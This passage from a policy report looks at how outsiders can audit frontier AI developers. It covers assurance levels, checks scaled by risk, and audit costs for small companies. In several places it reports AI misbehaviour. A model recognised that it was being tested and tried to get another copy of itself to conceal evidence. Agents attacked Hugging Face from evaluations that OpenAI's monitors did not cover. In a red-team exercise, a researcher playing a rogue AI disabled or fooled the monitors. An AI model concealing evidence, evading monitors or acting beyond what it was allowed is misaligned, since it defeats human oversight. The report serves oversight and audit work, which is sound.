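A model may also recognise that it is being tested. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol had substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation environment. Such awareness makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of how the model would behave elsewhere, though it does not prove that the model would have behaved differently.

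METR drew some comfort from how openly the model misbehaved, because if OpenAI could detect and report cheating, it could probably also detect something worse, such as an attempt to gain power. METR would worry more if a later model misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. The incidents OpenAI had shared included an attempt by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. Bank supervisors have an easier job here because, although falling loan losses can give false comfort for a while, loans can't learn to avoid detection.

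METR also found it reassuring that OpenAI monitored its internal use of models extensively. About two weeks later, agents running GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype attacked Hugging Face from evaluations that OpenAI's automated monitors did not cover. METR was not wrong, because it had written about internal use and not evaluations, but a reader could easily have taken its remark as reassurance about the whole company. Brundage and colleagues call it an abstraction error when people wrongly extend a sound finding about one part of a company to the rest.

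### What an outsider can check now

An auditor may be able to establish who approved a model's release even if they cannot establish whether the model is safe. Like a financial audit, this depends on records, and comparing two dates takes little knowledge of machine learning. The ratings below are this report's own judgement.

| Claim | Evidence | How well an outsider can check it now |
|---|---|---|
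| Two people approved every copy of the weights | Access logs and changes to the access system | Well, if no one who can copy weights can also edit the logs |
| Testing finished before the release decision | Dated test records and the signed decision | Well |
| Staff could stop a test at night | An unannounced drill | Well |
| The model in use is the one the auditor tested | Statistical comparison of the two models' answers | Fairly well, with enough access |
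| The company has no hidden training runs | A full account of its computing power | Poorly, because such accounting is technically difficult |
| The model lacks a dangerous ability | Capability tests | Well for weak models, poorly near the frontier |
| The model would not evade its monitors | Tests, internal incidents and training records | Poorly |

Record checks like those in the upper rows could have exposed the gap in OpenAI's monitoring. But a signed approval for a release doesn't prove that the signer read the test results, and a company can follow a careful procedure and still release a dangerous model.

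METR also wants outsiders to collect better evidence on the claims in the lower rows. Its proposal, *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, covers three questions: what a developer's internal incidents reveal and whether training might be hiding worse behaviour, whether internal agents could do serious harm undetected, and how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. Each requires access to the company as well as the model. METR takes no payment for this work, which protects its independence but limits how many companies it can cover.

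Researchers have given more attention to measuring risk than to organising the people who manage it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, a 29-author paper led from Oxford, covers how to plan risk management and how to identify, analyse, evaluate and reduce risk. To keep the paper manageable, it leaves out monitoring and review, recording and reporting, and consultation, which it notes that other proposals call "risk governance". It may add these subjects later, and it cautions that a short list of problems in an area does not mean the area is well developed.

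The omission is understandable, but it leaves a gap where progress may be easiest. The paper separates problems that lack a scientific answer from problems where people broadly agree on the answer but have not put it into practice. Many governance weaknesses are probably of the second kind. For example, a developer can decide who may restart a test without any new scientific discovery. The paper does raise two problems that matter for any scheme that scales checks. Companies may game the categories that determine their duties, and there is no standard way to list what a product depends on when it combines models from several suppliers.

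### Four levels of outside audit

An audit based on three weeks of access to a model should not carry the same label as one based on two years inside the company. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence readers should have in an audit's findings.

| Level | Time and access | What it can still miss | Rough cost | Feasible, as estimated in January 2026 |
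|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; several versions of a model and a few internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; decision records, interviews, and the model without safeguards | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
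| AAL-3, high | Several years; every model, record and relevant employee | Sabotaged monitoring or collusion | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, surprise inspections and checks on chips | Entirely new ways to evade checks | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the developers closest to the state of the art. The dates for the top two levels depend on heavy investment starting soon, and the costs are very uncertain. The highest level would suit an arms-control agreement better than an annual audit, since auditors at that level assume that the company is trying hard to deceive them.

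The grades describe the auditor's confidence rather than the developer's safety, so an auditor could conclude at AAL-3 that a company's safeguards are terrible. No amount of access can fully make up for gaps in scientific knowledge. Even at AAL-3, auditors might miss a flaw in the best available training methods because no one in the industry knows about it.

Several of the paper's many authors work for organisations that evaluate or insure AI systems, so they have an interest in a market for audits. Miles Brundage, the lead author, formerly led policy work at OpenAI. He founded AVERI, a non-profit that promotes such audits and, according to Fortune (2026), launched alongside the paper. The paper nevertheless acknowledges the limits of a cheap audit. At AAL-1, auditors take the company's statements largely at face value, and the paper acknowledges that some professions would not call this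 an audit.

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol looks closest to AAL-1. OpenAI had to approve the published text and could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on confidential information. METR says OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the White House Accord specifies no single method of testing, so an assessment like this would be allowed under it. If the signatories had to publish the level of each audit, customers could at least tell a three-week test from a six-month investigation.

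### Three companies under the present rules

The following example is this report's own, and all three companies are hypothetical.

The first company has 40 employees, $2 billion from investors and no revenue. It trained one model, as capable as any in the world, with 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations. The model writes most of the company's code, and a public release is six months away.

The second company has 600 employees and €120 million in annual revenue. It adapts freely downloadable models for hospitals and insurers. The model it uses most took 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train, and the company's changes added about 1% to that.

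The third has 5,000 employees, $30 billion in revenue and several frontier models. It signed both the EU code and the accord.

| Rules | 40-person developer | 600-person adapter | 5,000-person developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Act and code | Safety duties when it offers the model in Europe, with simpler governance roles if it signs the code | Few safety duties, which rest mainly with the original developer unless the changes amount to a new model | Full duties, with separate people for oversight, ownership, monitoring and assurance |
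| State laws | Incident reports now and a short public report on release, but no framework or audit | None of these duties | Framework, risk summaries and, from 2028, an annual audit in Illinois |
| White House Accord | Nothing | Nothing | All four layers |

The large developer has to meet the accord's deadlines while it prepares for the state laws. The adapter has little to do under these rules, which is mostly reasonable, although hospitals and insurers have their own rules.

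The 40-person developer's duties are lightest in the six months before release, when the model already has access to the company's systems and a thief would gain most from stealing it. The accord's preamble, as quoted by The Western Journal, refers to "every company that is training and deploying frontier models", but this company didn't sign, and nobody has asked it to.

### Assigning checks by risk

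A better scheme would start with what each company could do wrong. It would consider what the company's best model can do without safeguards, which systems the model can reach, which mistakes would be irreversible, and how many people could each make such a mistake alone. Where no test results exist yet, Mougan and colleagues suggest using early indicators such as training data, development methods and the planned scale of release. A company's size would then determine only how it carries out the checks it needs.

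On these questions, the 40-person developer is about as dangerous as the large one. It has fewer models and no customers, but its weights are just as valuable, and two engineers could probably copy them. For the adapter, a two-person rule for the original weights would be pointless because anyone can download them. The adapter's main risks are that its changes weaken the model's safeguards or that one employee alters a system that a hospital relies on.

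Some checks should form a floor for all three:

- A named executive answers for each serious risk.
- No one can release a model, change one in use or copy secret weights alone, and the system blocks any attempt.
- The company keeps a register of its models and of every place where agents run, and compares it with the places its monitors cover.
- Anyone on duty can stop a test, and someone who does not need the results approves the restart.
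- Staff can reach an outside director without going through the chief executive.
- The company promptly reports serious incidents to the authorities and to anyone affected.

None of these requires a department. The register might take the adapter a week to compile, and the 40-person developer even less. Above the floor, the checks would differ:

| Check | 40-person developer | 600-person adapter | 5,000-person developer |
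|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of a release | Chief executive, with an outside director able to block it | A manager outside the product team | Executives, with a board committee able to delay it |
| Challenge to the builders | One executive with no research or product duties, and hired testers | A risk manager who may have other, compatible duties | A chief risk officer with a permanent staff |
| Internal audit | An outside firm that reports to the director | An outside firm, mainly checking changes to live systems | Its own team, with hired specialists |
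| Outside audit | AAL-2 before release | Tests of major adaptations; AAL-1 if one comes near the frontier | AAL-2 now, and AAL-3 once it is practical |

The 40-person developer gets the same level of outside audit as the large one, although no current rule would require this. It doesn't get the same committees, because one well-informed director can follow what is happening at a developer with a single model and a single building. No director could do that at the large developer, so it needs formal reports.

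Small developers can hire outside firms to provide internal audit, specialist tests, overnight monitoring and a confidential line for staff. Several could also set up a joint audit body, much as a small bank can use another company in its group for audits. Brundage and colleagues expect auditors with several clients to recognise patterns and spread good practice. But a shared supplier can also spread mistakes, as the incidents at Irregular's clients show, so a developer should have someone else repeat its most important tests.

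Only the company can give an outside monitor the authority to stop its AI agents, so their contract should let the monitor halt an agent first and explain why afterwards.

### The burden on small entrants

Fixed costs fall hardest on small companies, as the research on section 404 found, and large developers might welcome rules that keep new rivals out. But these costs would not be a serious difficulty for the 40-person developer. Suppose an AAL-2 audit costs $1 million, outsourced internal audit $300,000, and the outside director and an expert adviser $200,000 together. If the company spends $400 million a year, mostly on computing, the $1.5 million total is less than 0.4% of its spending. For SSI, the same AAL-2 audit would cost about one seven-thousandth of the money it has raised.

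A three-month audit just before release could let a competitor release first, which may hurt a developer more than the audit fees. Campos and colleagues would reduce the delay by having most of the work done before training ends, including describing how harm might occur, setting limits on acceptable risk and specifying the safeguards each level of ability requires. Only the measurements and an open-ended search for unexpected dangers would have to wait for the finished model. Auditors could also examine access controls and decision records months in advance.

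The objection is stronger for a company with $10 million that nears the frontier by training on a larger model's answers. An AAL-1 audit would cost 3% to 6% of its money, and an AAL-2 audit at least 10%. A few such companies might give up. But if the model is that capable, letting the company skip the audit would shift the risk to the people the model might harm. It would be fairer for someone else to help pay for the audit. According to Exame, Nvidia agreed to invest in SSI only after getting rare access to its secret research. An investor with that much leverage could also insist on an outside audit and fund it. A start-up whose model is well behind the frontier would need to meet only the floor.

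Exempting small developers would also be unfair to careful ones. Brundage and colleagues argue that when only some companies submit to audits, those companies bear the cost while the public remains exposed to risks from the rest. But small companies need to help draft the standards, because a standard requiring a 50-person safety department would exclude a 40-person developer even if it protected its model weights well.

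### The charge of paperwork

A sceptic could accept the cost of these checks and still doubt that they have any effect. Banks that were legally required to create risk committees did not become measurably safer, and Silicon Valley Bank had a risk committee throughout the period before it failed. A developer could likewise appoint a risk owner, fill in a risk register and carry on as before.

The criticism is right about checks that only produce documents, but it is weaker against checks that physically prevent an action. If the system prevents an engineer from copying the weights until a second person approves, it doesn't matter whether the engineer believes in the policy. The floor therefore contains more preventive checks than reports, and the outside director in the example can block a release rather than just read about it. Ellul and Yerramilli's research on banks is consistent with this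 reasoning.

Companies can also test a control by attacking it. In its June 2026 progress report, METR (2026) describes an exercise in which a researcher played a rogue AI model and disabled or fooled existing monitors with modest effort. A policy document would not have revealed this weakness. Giving the monitors access to the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have exposed the attempt almost immediately. METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to succeed, presumably because monitors can read much of their reasoning.

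Most developers could run simpler drills. An outside auditor could ask an engineer to try to copy a decoy set of weights alone, or trigger a false alert at 3 a.m. and time how long the staff take to stop the agents. A drill tests whether a rule holds when someone tries to break it, which checking records for second signatures does not. A 40-person company could do both drills in a day, and a measured response time or a failure to respond would be hard to dismiss as paperwork. The results would not show that the model is safe, and there is still no study of whether developers with better controls have fewer incidents.
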